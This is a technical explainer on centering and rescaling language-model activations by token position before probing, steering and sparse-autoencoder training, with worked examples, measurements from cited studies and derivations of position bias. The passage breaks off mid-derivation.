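# Centering and rescaling language-model activations by token position before probing, steering and dictionary training

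## Activations, token positions and the preprocessing steps

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called the token's activation. Researchers analyze activations to find out what information a model has about a text, to change the model's behavior, or to break its internal state into parts that a person can name. An activation depends on both the content of the text and the token's position in the sequence, and the first token is often an extreme outlier. Most methods of analysis have no separate input for position, so they fit its effects along with those of content. Researchers therefore often drop the first token, subtract an average, or divide by a vector length before fitting anything. These steps are not interchangeable, and some delete information that a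 later analysis may need.

### The residual stream and token positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each block computes an update from the current sum and adds it to the stream, where it stays unless a later block cancels it.

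*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) indexes each activation by position and layer. The preprocessing steps work on one layer at a time, so here we label each activation by text and position instead. Let x(c, t) be the d-dimensional activation vector of text c at position t, counting positions from 0.

Only the attention blocks move information between positions, and in these models they move it only forward, so the activation at position t can depend only on tokens 0 to t. The token at position 0 therefore has no context. Many tokenizers put the same special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, which makes its activation identical in every text. If the tokenizer adds no such token, position 0 holds the first token of the text, and the activation varies only with that token. Spike tokens also usually occur at position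 0. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for tokens whose activations have a few extremely large coordinates.

### Why direction matters more than length

Before each block, a transformer normalizes the activation. In the Llama family, as Sun and colleagues set out, the step is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length (norm) of the vector x. Doubling x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) identifies this step as exactly a projection onto a sphere of radius √d, leaving aside a learned gain per coordinate and a small constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, first subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates from each of them. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation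 of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that this subtraction removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and that the rest of the operation rescales the result to length √d. They passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that norms in the residual stream grow with depth. Normalization cut the standard deviation of those norms by a factor of 10 to 100.

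The blocks therefore receive an activation's direction but almost no information about its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether information about concepts is also carried by direction rather than length. On seven models and four datasets (one for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment), they trained one linear classifier on raw activations, one on activations scaled to length 1, and one on length alone. The classifiers trained on scaled activations performed nearly as well as those trained on raw activations, while those trained on length alone performed near chance.

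Length still has an effect because updates are additive, so the same update turns a long activation less than a short one. Adding (0, 5) to the vector (5, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, while adding it to (30, 0) turns that vector by about 9. Researchers who edit activations have to account for this. Aparin and Gaintseva found that under strong edits, a modest increase in length lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the intended effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a vector added at one layer does not simply reappear in later layers, because normalization and the feed-forward blocks respond to it non-linearly.

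### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation. Its usual form is logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), with σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The weights w define a direction, and the probe's score is the projection of x onto that direction plus an offset. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses this form without the offset to test whether the residual stream encodes a given piece of information. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it.

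A mean-difference steering vector comes from two sets of texts, one with a property and one without. The researcher averages the activations of each set, subtracts, and adds the result to activations while the model is running:

v = mean(x | with) − mean(x | without), then x → x + αv

The number α sets the strength. Aparin and Gaintseva build v from 256 pairs of examples, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and scale v to length 1. If the texts with the property are also longer, their last tokens come later in the sequence, and v then includes a difference in position as well as the difference in meaning.

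A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set, the dictionary. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the formula is

x̂ = b + Σ z_j d_j, with z = TopK(W(x − b))

The directions d_j make up the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognizable feature of text. An SAE can learn to subtract a global average by itself, using the offset b. But b is the same vector for all tokens, so the SAE has to use dictionary directions to account for averages that differ by position.

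### The steps and their formulas

Two questions apply to every step. What error does it remove from the fit? And what information does it remove or distort?

**First-token exclusion** means using only activations with t ≥ 1 for fitting, evaluation or both. Many researchers also exclude other special tokens, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, exclude padding (filler that brings texts to equal length) and keep the special tokens in their main training runs. Exclusion solves the outlier problem only in models whose spike tokens occur mainly at the first position.

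**Global centering** replaces each activation x(c, t) with x(c, t) − μ, where μ is the average over all texts and positions. The standard reason, given in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for a vision model, is that an SAE would otherwise also learn the offset that all examples share. Some researchers then divide by a scale. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) centers and scales SAE inputs with the mean and root mean square of the training tokens. In probing, researchers more often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the training set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this, using one probe per layer for all positions. It computes the statistics from the training split only, so that they contain no information from the test texts.

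Probe training usually penalizes large weights equally across coordinates, even though the coordinates' variances differ. A coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to influence the probe, so without scaling, the penalty limits its influence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) scales the 2,560 coordinates of its activations for this reason, and saves the scaling constants with each probe for converting the probe's weights into a steering vector. The conversion needs these constants because a probe on scaled data computes w · (x − μ)/s, coordinate by coordinate, which corresponds to the direction w/s in the original space.

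*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) observes that most earlier work probes raw activations, and that standardization cannot change whether a concept is linearly separable, since it is an affine map and the probe has an offset. This argument applies when every activation is shifted and scaled by the same constants, but not when preprocessing subtracts a different vector at each position.

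**Position centering** is such a step. It replaces x(c, t) by x(c, t) − μ_t, where μ_t is the average over many texts at position t. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, provide a decomposition that makes its effect explicit:

x(c, t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid(c, t)

Here pos_t = μ_t − μ is the average effect of position, ctx_c is the average activation of text c over its positions, minus μ, and resid(c, t) is the remainder. The scheme has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, with text and position as the factors. Global centering removes only μ, while position centering removes μ + pos_t and leaves ctx_c + resid(c, t). The residual includes any interaction between position and content, so position centering does not remove it.

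**Position standardization** goes on to divide by a scale measured at the same position. The scale can be a vector s_t that holds one standard deviation per coordinate, or a single typical norm

r_t = √( mean over texts of ‖x(c, t) − μ_t‖² )

Dividing by r_t scales all activations at position t by the same factor, which preserves the angles between centered activations. Dividing by s_t changes those angles, and the result depends on the choice of axes. That dependence is awkward because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the residual stream along with the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behavior.

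**Per-token normalization** replaces x by x/‖x‖, using no data beyond the token itself. Gao and colleagues first subtract one number, the mean of the token's coordinates, from every coordinate, as LayerNorm does, and then scale to length 1. This subtraction is easy to confuse with global and position centering, which subtract a mean vector computed across texts.

Gupta and colleagues point out that two learned vectors can undo normalization inside a network if all vectors share the same constants, but no fixed set of parameters can undo it if the constants are computed separately for each vector. The same applies to preprocessing. Global centering is reversible, and so are position centering and standardization for anyone who has stored the constants, knows t and has no zero scales. Per-token normalization is reversible only if the researcher keeps every norm.

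### A worked example

In a small example, two texts, A and B, each have three token positions, with a two-dimensional activation at each position. Position 0 holds a BOS token with a spike, so both texts have the same activation there. Activations at position 2 are twice as long as those at position 1.

| Step | t = 0, both texts | A, t = 1 | A, t = 2 | B, t = 1 | B, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
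| Raw activations | (30, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (5, 0) | (10, 0) |
| First-token exclusion | left out | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (5, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Global centering | (16, −2) | (−11, 2) | (−8, 6) | (−9, −2) | (−4, −2) |
| Position centering | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 4) | (1, −2) | (2, −4) |
| Position standardization, per coordinate | undefined | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Position standardization, typical norm | undefined | (−0.45, 0.89) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.45, −0.89) |
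| Per-token normalization | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The global mean is (14, 2), which is far from every activation because it includes the spike at position 0. After global centering, all four ordinary activations have a negative first coordinate, and the angle between A and B at position 1 falls from 53 degrees to 23. The order of the steps matters because leaving out position 0 before centering changes the mean to (6, 3), and the same two activations are then at a right angle once centered.

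The position means are (30, 0), (4, 2) and (8, 4). Subtracting them removes both the spike and the drift from position 1 to position 2, leaving only the difference between the two texts. Position centering removes whatever all the texts share at a given position, whether it comes from position or from content. If B were a second copy of A, for example, every activation would equal its position mean, and centering would return all zeros.

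Standardization makes positions 1 and 2 identical. With only two texts, per-coordinate scaling always yields 1 or −1 where it is defined. This helps if the doubling in length is a side effect of position. But if the contrast between A and B doubled because the model had seen more evidence by then, standardization removes that information, whereas position centering would have kept it. At position 0 the scale is zero, so the division fails. This will happen in any model with a fixed BOS token unless the code sets a minimum scale or excludes the position.

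Per-token normalization also makes positions 1 and 2 identical within each text, and it tames the spike. But the BOS token lands on (1, 0), exactly where text B's tokens lie. Length was the only thing that set them apart. (The variant that first subtracts the mean over coordinates would be useless in this example, since in two dimensions it leaves just two possible outputs.)

### Principal components and unexplained variance

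The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most after global centering. In the example, PC1 is roughly (0.99, −0.14), close to the axis of the spike, and accounts for 95% of the variance. Excluding position 0 lowers its share to 71% and changes its direction to (0.45, −0.89), the line along which texts A and B differ.

The standard score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

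FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − μ‖²

A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always predicting the global mean scores 1. Delisle and Tan add a content FVU, which is the same ratio after removing the PC1 component from the numerator and the denominator. With w₁ for PC1's share of the variance, the two scores are related by

FVU = w₁ · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(content)

where FVU(PC1) is the ratio for the PC1 component alone. Suppose a dictionary in the example rebuilds PC1 perfectly and puts the mean in place of everything else. Its FVU is 0.05, which looks excellent, and its content FVU is 1.

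Preprocessing also affects FVU by changing its denominator. For the six activations, the squared distances from the global mean sum to 850 before position centering and 50 after it. A dictionary with a total squared error of 25 in both cases would therefore have an FVU of 0.03 on the raw activations and 0.5 on the position-centered ones.

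## How activations vary with position: measurements

The average activation shifts gradually from one position to the next along the whole sequence, but changes abruptly at spike tokens. Anyone measuring the gradual shift has to exclude these tokens first.

### The gradual offset

Song and Zhong measured the gradual shift by estimating the position part pos_t and the context part ctx_c of their decomposition at every layer of four pretrained models. They ran about 6,400 sequences of web text, Wikipedia or code through each model and excluded the first token because the attention it receives distorts the results. Sequences were at most 512 tokens long, so the measurements do not cover later positions.

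| Model and text | How the model encodes position | Relative norm of position part | Estimated rank | Cosine with context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | learned vector per position | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT, web text | learned vector per position | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM, web text | attention penalty for distance | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, web text | rotation inside attention | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |
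| Llama 2, Wikipedia | rotation inside attention | 0.07 | 8.7 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, code | rotation inside attention | 0.21 | 8.7 | 0.19 |

All figures are averages over layers. The relative norm compares the position parts with the centered activations, each along the direction in which it varies most:

relative norm = ‖P‖ / ‖M‖

P is the matrix of the vectors pos_t, M is the matrix of the vectors x(c, t) − μ, and ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. The square of the ratio of the two norms is a ratio of variances, but it is not position's share of the total variance, because each norm measures only one direction.

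The relative norm differs greatly between layers, which the averages do not show. On web text, GPT-2's relative norm is 0.97 or higher from the input through layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.075 at the last layer. Its square at layer 6 is 0.96, which means that position alone produces 96% as much variance along one direction as all influences together produce along PC1. At the last layer, position produces only 0.6% as much. The position effect is therefore far larger for a probe or dictionary on GPT-2's middle layers than for one on its output. The effect also depends on the text, and on code the relative norm at layer 6 is only 0.67.

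The rank estimate is the number of directions in which the position part stands out from noise. It is 9 to 12, far below the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 or the 4,096 of Llama 2. Neighboring positions have similar vectors, and together the vectors trace a slow curve, often a spiral. Song and Zhong also computed a stricter measure, the stable rank, which is the total squared size of the position part divided by its squared size along the strongest direction. The stable rank is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2 but 1.00 in many layers of Llama 2, where the position means vary along almost a single line.

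When Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens, the position part kept its low rank (10.4) and smooth shape. Random tokens have no distinct openings and later passages, so these properties probably don't come from how documents are built. The smoothness does depend on the training data. Small transformers trained only on addition problems had position parts with abrupt breaks, so results from language models may not carry over to models trained on other data.

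GPT-2 appears to use the part of its activations that depends on position. In more than 43% of its attention heads, attention scores computed from position means alone were highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. This helps explain why many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. Position centering doesn't change the model, but it removes information that these heads use from the activations being analyzed.

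The context part mostly reflects the document. In GPT-2, its average cosine similarity was 0.44 between sequences from the same document and 0.10 between sequences from different documents. Song and Zhong did not study the residual closely, but they note that it is not negligible and contains information about individual tokens.

### Why the angle to the context part matters

Subtracting pos_t leaves ctx_c in place whatever the angle between the two vectors, but their cosine affects how much position shifts a measurement along ctx_c. Suppose the position part has length 10 and a researcher measures activations along the direction of one text's context part. Position shifts the reading by 0.5 if the cosine is 0.05, as in GPT-2, and by 3.2 if it is 0.32, as in Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. Centering therefore corrects a larger shift in Llama 2, but a badly estimated position mean also causes a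 larger error there. If the estimated mean is 20% too long, perhaps because it comes from a different kind of text, the reading is off by 0.1 in GPT-2 and 0.64 in Llama 2.

Some researchers remove a direction entirely by projecting activations onto the space orthogonal to it, which does delete content. Projecting out the direction of pos_t removes a fraction of the context part's squared length equal to the squared cosine between the two, which is 0.25% at a cosine of 0.05 and 10% at 0.32. Song and Zhong put the cosine between random vectors at about 0.1, so the two parts are close to orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT but not in Llama 2. The Llama 2 cosines also vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.27 across layers.

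### How position enters models without position vectors

GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, so we would expect their activations to have a position part. Llama 2, like most current open models, instead uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that position affects their match only through the distance between the two tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traced two routes by which absolute position still enters the activations.

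One route is the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. A token at position t divides its attention among t + 1 tokens, and this number grows along the sequence. A simplified case shows how that creates an offset. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens so far, the BOS token contributes the vector v₀, and every other token contributes v̄ on average. The average output at position t is then

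v̄ + (v₀ − v̄) / (t + 1)

This offset lies along a single direction and shrinks smoothly, from 1/2 of v₀ − v̄ at position 1 to 1/11 at position 10 and 1/101 at position 100. Real heads do not attend equally to all positions, but the offset in this example has the low rank and smoothness that Song and Zhong measured.

The other route is the residual stream. Later tokens attend to position 0, and the attention output added to their activations can vary with position and affect attention in the next layers.

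Ruscio and colleagues predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, then checked how much adding the tokens' absolute positions improved the prediction. In the most affected heads, the explained variance rose by 0.05 in a Llama 3.2 model, 0.11 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.24 in Mistral 7B. In Llama, the average gain was almost the same for random tokens as for natural text. This gain was concentrated at the start of the sequence. It dropped about fourfold after the first five positions, halved again after the first twelve, and was small beyond position 25.

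They separated the two routes by switching off the causal mask. In the first five positions, the mask accounted for 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. These shares are approximate, because the models were not trained to run without a mask and the calculation assumes that the effects of the two routes add up. The study also concerns attention scores rather than position means, so the drop after 25 tokens only suggests where those means change fastest. The newest model in Song and Zhong's table is Llama 2, from 2023, so a similar table for recent models would be useful.

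### Outlier coordinates in BERT-type models

Earlier work on BERT-type models, which read text in both directions, found that nearly all tokens have outliers in the same coordinates. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) examined more than 3.5 million activations from each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model. Coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT's activations, and coordinate 588 held the largest in all of RoBERTa's.

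The same coordinates stood out in the models' input position vectors, and a linear probe that predicted a token's position relied on them more than on the average coordinate. Luo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the version with them. Without position vectors, RoBERTa cannot tell the order of words, and its perplexity was 354 instead of 4.3. This weakens the comparison, since the outliers may have been missing because the model had learned so little.

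Global centering is enough to remove these outliers even if they come from position vectors, because a value that all tokens share is part of the global mean. Luo and colleagues instead set the outlier coordinates to zero. This lowered the average cosine similarity between random words in RoBERTa from above 0.5 in most layers to close to zero. Accuracy at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose by about one percentage point in both models.

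### How spike tokens form

In models that read from left to right, extreme activation values occur at only a few tokens. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern across the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks write huge values, or spikes, into a few coordinates. The spikes stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and then one or more late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The fourth creates the spikes and the 62nd cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the 14th creates them and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the spikes persist. Activations taken before the spikes are created or after they are cancelled don't need to be corrected for them.

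The early blocks responsible are feed-forward blocks. In these models, a feed-forward block computes two linear functions of its normalized input h, passes one of them through a smooth gate, and multiplies the results. For spike tokens the gate lets values through nearly unchanged, which makes the output a quadratic function of h. In the spike coordinates, a single direction s dominates that function:

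output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k · d · cos²θ

Here λ_k is a large constant for coordinate k, and θ is the angle between h and s. The last step holds because a normalized input has length √d. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096, and an input in a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/64 with s, which gives an output of about λ_k. An input with a cosine of 0.5 would give 1,024 λ_k. The spike coordinates have nearly the same s, so they rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

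Almost any token at position 0 meets this condition. A token there can attend only to itself, so the attention block reduces to the same linear map for every prompt, and this map turns the token's vector toward s. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven models. Between 98.4% (Qwen2.5) and 99.9% (Qwen3) of them became spike tokens, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

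A BOS token is therefore not necessary for the unusual activation at position 0. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) removed BOS and found that the model still lengthened that activation and turned it in a consistent direction within two layers.

Ruscio and colleagues reach a different conclusion about attention sinks, which they attribute to the token rather than its position. When they moved BOS to position 8, the strongest head gave that position an average attention of 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.94 in Mistral 7B. When they replaced BOS at position 0 with an uncommon token, attention to position 0 fell below 0.05 in Llama. But with BOS at position 8, position 0 still received 0.59 in Llama, so position seems to matter too. These results do not contradict Sun and colleagues outright, because Sun and colleagues measured extreme coordinates rather than attention. They do suggest that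 anyone who joins several texts into one sequence, each with its own BOS, should check for a spike at every BOS token as well as at position 0.

### Delimiters and the Llama 2 figures

Periods and newlines can also become spike tokens, at any position. Their embeddings align closely with the learned gains of RMSNorm, so their vectors are unusually large after normalization. According to Sun and colleagues, several early heads then make the delimiter attend almost entirely to itself, whatever came before it. The delimiter is then much like the first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same linear maps turn it toward s.

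Delimiter spikes may explain the unusual figures for Llama 2. Suppose 1% of texts have a spike of length 1,000 at some position. The mean at that position then contains a spike vector of length 10. The average over any text with a spike also contains part of that spike. The position and context parts would then share a direction, which would raise their cosine, and the position means would vary mainly along one line, consistent with the stable rank of 1.00. Like the spikes, the relative norm in Llama 2 also barely changes between the input and the last layer (0.146 to 0.154 on web text).

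Song and Zhong left out the first token but do not mention leaving out delimiters. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the relative norm of 0.14 understates how far ordinary tokens in Llama 2 shift with position, because spikes inflate the variance in the denominator. Subtracting a position mean that includes spikes would also add a small negative spike to every ordinary token at that position.

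### From spikes to attention sinks

Normalization connects spikes to attention sinks. If an activation has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1, its length is about 1,002, and RMSNorm scales it to length 64. The spike coordinate becomes 63.9 and the others shrink to 0.06, so almost none of the token's own content remains. Spike tokens have their extreme values in the same coordinates and in similar proportions, so they look nearly identical after normalization. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between spike tokens, although these tokens had differed before the spike appeared.

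An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Because spike tokens have nearly identical inputs, their keys are nearly constant and occupy only one or two dimensions. A head can learn queries that match this fixed key in every text, which makes the spike token an attention sink.

But sinks can form without spikes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing a few settings at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of the text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

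| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama-style model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output gated by the current activation, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

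Adding an extra normalization after each block, which keeps any single block from writing an enormous value into the residual stream, shrank spikes by a factor of seven but hardly changed the sink ratio. Training only on late positions produced far fewer sinks but made spikes ten times as large. Perplexity was similar in all five models, so neither spikes nor sinks seem necessary for good predictions. Because high attention to a token does not show that its activation is extreme, a researcher who wants to exclude outliers should look for them in the activations themselves.

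### Activation lengths by position

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares activation lengths in GPT-2 Medium at the first position and at all others, using 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In models with LayerNorm, the first activation was nearly ten times as long as the rest. In those without it, the first activation's length stayed between about 300 and 500 at all layers, similar to the lengths at other positions. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that large spikes depend on the type of normalization.

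*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the main amplification happens in a single layer and that the first token's extreme values are hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those of other tokens. This ratio compares individual coordinates, so it can't be compared directly with the factor of ten, which compares the lengths of whole vectors. In the example above, the spike coordinate is 1,000 times as large as an ordinary one, but the whole activation, with a length of 1,002, is only 16 times as long as one with 4,096 coordinates of size 1.

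In Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, *OrthoRank* (2025) found that the first token's normalized activation hardly changed direction after the layer where the sink formed, as expected from its large norm before normalization. The other tokens' activations kept changing direction and gradually became more aligned with the sink token's. Projecting the spike direction out of all tokens would therefore remove more of the ordinary tokens' activations in deeper layers. Excluding the spike token instead avoids this problem.

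Activation lengths also vary among ordinary tokens, by different amounts in different models. Aparin and Gaintseva measured their coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) at the last token of a prompt. Lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more at most layers of Gemma. The researchers tentatively attribute Gemma's greater variation to its extra normalization after each block. In all models, lengths varied least after the last layer. Because prompts differ in length, these figures mix differences between positions with differences between texts. They still suggest that dividing by one typical norm per position would even out activation lengths better in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma.

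## What subtracting a position mean does: derivations

Subtracting the position mean μ_t keeps an analysis from depending on which positions each set of texts contributes, but it also removes content that tends to occur at particular positions. Algebra gives the exact size of both effects for mean-difference vectors and least-squares probes, and a good idea of what to expect for logistic probes and SAEs.

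### How unequal positions bias a mean-difference vector

Suppose set 1 contains texts with a concept and set 0 contains texts without it. Let p₁(t) be the share of set 1's activations that come from position t, and p₀(t) the same share for set 0. Take μ_t from a large corpus of general text. Assume that activations in set 1 differ from μ_t by the same vector a₁, on average, at every position, and that those in set 0 differ from it by a₀. The concept difference is then Δ = a₁ − a₀. The average over set 1 is

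Σ_t p₁(t) (μ_t + a₁) = a₁ + Σ_t p₁(t) μ_t

because the shares sum to 1. Subtracting the same expression for set 0 gives the mean-difference vector:

v = Δ + Σ_t (p₁(t) − p₀(t)) μ_t

The second term is a bias unrelated to the concept. It vanishes when both sets have the same position distribution, whatever the position means are. For a vector built from the last token of each prompt, pairing prompts with equal numbers of tokens is enough to remove it.

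Global centering does not remove the bias, because it subtracts the same μ from both averages and leaves v unchanged. Only differences between position means affect the bias, so we can replace μ_t in the formula with pos_t. The bias therefore lies in the span of the vectors pos_t, which Song and Zhong estimated to have about ten dimensions, but it can still be large.

Matching the average position of the two sets removes the bias only if the position means drift along a straight line at a constant rate. With a drift of 0.1 per position, the bias is 1 if the sets' average positions are 30 and 20, and 0 if both are 25. But real position means follow a curve, and a spike affects only one position, so matching the whole distribution of positions is safer.

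ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, makes a simpler version of this argument about steering vectors. The post treats an activation as a feature plus a "centre" that all activations at a layer share. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" cancels the centre and leaves love − hate. This would help explain why vectors built from pairs do less damage to a model's abilities, although the author had not tested it systematically. The formula above adds a condition. Part of the centre depends on position, so it cancels completely only if both activations come from the same position.

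### A worked example with a spike

Suppose the first token of every text has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, where all other tokens have 0. Set 1 pools 10 tokens per text and set 0 pools 20. The first token makes up 1/10 of set 1 and 1/20 of set 0, so the spike adds

(1/10 − 1/20) × 1,000 = 50

to the difference. If the concept difference is 2 along another axis, the result is v = (50, 2). Its cosine with the true direction is 2/√(50² + 2²) = 0.04.

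Scaling this vector to length 1 and adding it to activations moves them 25 times as far along the spike coordinate as along the concept axis. The vector is also a poor probe, because the concept changes the score v · x by only 2 × 2 = 4. If ordinary tokens vary in the spike coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, that variation contributes a standard deviation of 50 to the score.

This can happen even when the sets differ only slightly in length. With 19 tokens per text in set 1 and 20 in set 0, the spike adds 2.6 and the cosine is 0.61.

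Excluding the first token, centering by position and pooling equal numbers of tokens all restore the vector (0, 2) in this example. Their results would differ if the later positions also drifted, because excluding the first token removes only the spike.

### How centering shrinks a real difference

Researchers often estimate μ_t from the same texts they analyze. If the concept is more common at some positions in those texts, μ_t contains part of the concept, and subtracting μ_t removes that part from the activations.

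Suppose half of all tokens are early and half are late. A share q of the late tokens and 1 − q of the early tokens carry the concept, which adds Δ to an activation. The average late activation is then m_L + qΔ, where m_L is the average of late tokens without the concept. The early average is m_E + (1 − q)Δ. Subtracting these averages leaves the following:

| | With the concept | Without the concept |
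|---|---|---|
| Late tokens | (1 − q)Δ | −qΔ |
| Early tokens | qΔ | −(1 − q)Δ |

Of the tokens with the concept, a share q are late and 1 − q are early, so their average is q(1 − q)Δ + (1 − q)qΔ = 2q(1 − q)Δ. The tokens without the concept average −2q(1 − q)Δ by the same calculation. The difference between the two is

v = 4q(1 − q)Δ

Without centering, the vector would be Δ + (2q − 1)(m_L − m_E), which keeps all of Δ but adds part of the offset between late and early positions.

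| q | Share of Δ left after centering | Share of the offset included without centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The loss is small when the concept depends only weakly on position, but it grows quickly as that dependence strengthens. For any number of positions and any pattern of shares, the factor 4q(1 − q) becomes 1 − R², where R² is the fraction of the label's variance that position explains. At q = 0.9, position explains 64% of that variance.

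Leaving the offset in can weaken the result or even reverse its sign. Suppose the concept raises activations by 1 along some axis, but late tokens are 5 lower than early ones along the same axis. At q = 0.9 the uncentered difference is 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, even though the concept raises activations at every position. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) describes such reversals, known as Simpson's paradox, in regressions with and without a control variable.

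The shrinkage does not change the vector's direction, so in this calculation it has no effect on a researcher who scales the vector to a fixed length. With real data, random error does not shrink along with the difference, so it makes up more of the resulting vector. Centering also makes comparisons of length misleading, because a concept with q = 0.9 then looks about a third as strong as an equally strong concept that is spread evenly over positions.

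If the concept adds Δ_L to late tokens and Δ_E to early ones, centering changes the direction. The centered vector is 2q(1 − q)(Δ_L + Δ_E), which weights the two equally. The concept part of the uncentered vector is qΔ_L + (1 − q)Δ_E, so at q = 0.9 it gives Δ_L nine times the weight of Δ_E. Neither weighting is wrong, and which one to use depends on the question being studied.

A researcher can remove the offset without the shrinkage by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it at each position, then averaging these differences. For any q between 0 and 1, the late difference in the table of centered activations is (1 − q)Δ + qΔ = Δ, and the early difference is also Δ.

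At q = 1 it fails because every late token has the concept and no early token does, so neither position has both kinds of token to compare. The uncentered vector is Δ + m_L − m_E, the centered one is zero, and no calculation on these texts can separate the concept from the offset. Separating them requires other texts, in which the concept also occurs early or some late tokens lack it.

### Least-squares probes and position indicators

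A least-squares probe chooses w and b to minimize the sum of (y − w · x − b)², where y is 1 for tokens with the concept and 0 for the others. Global centering makes no difference to it, since

w · (x − μ) + b = w · x + (b − w · μ)

and the intercept b can take any value. The same rearrangement with position means gives an intercept of b − w · μ_t, which differs by position. A single intercept cannot do this unless w · μ_t happens to be the same everywhere.

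Position centering is equivalent to giving the probe a separate intercept β_t for each position. In regression terms, this means adding one indicator variable per position, which is 1 for tokens at that position and 0 elsewhere. For any fixed w, the best β_t makes the errors at position t average zero:

β_t = ȳ_t − w · μ_t

Here ȳ_t is the average label at position t in the training set, and μ_t is the average activation there. With this β_t, the error for each token becomes

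(y − ȳ_t) − w · (x − μ_t)

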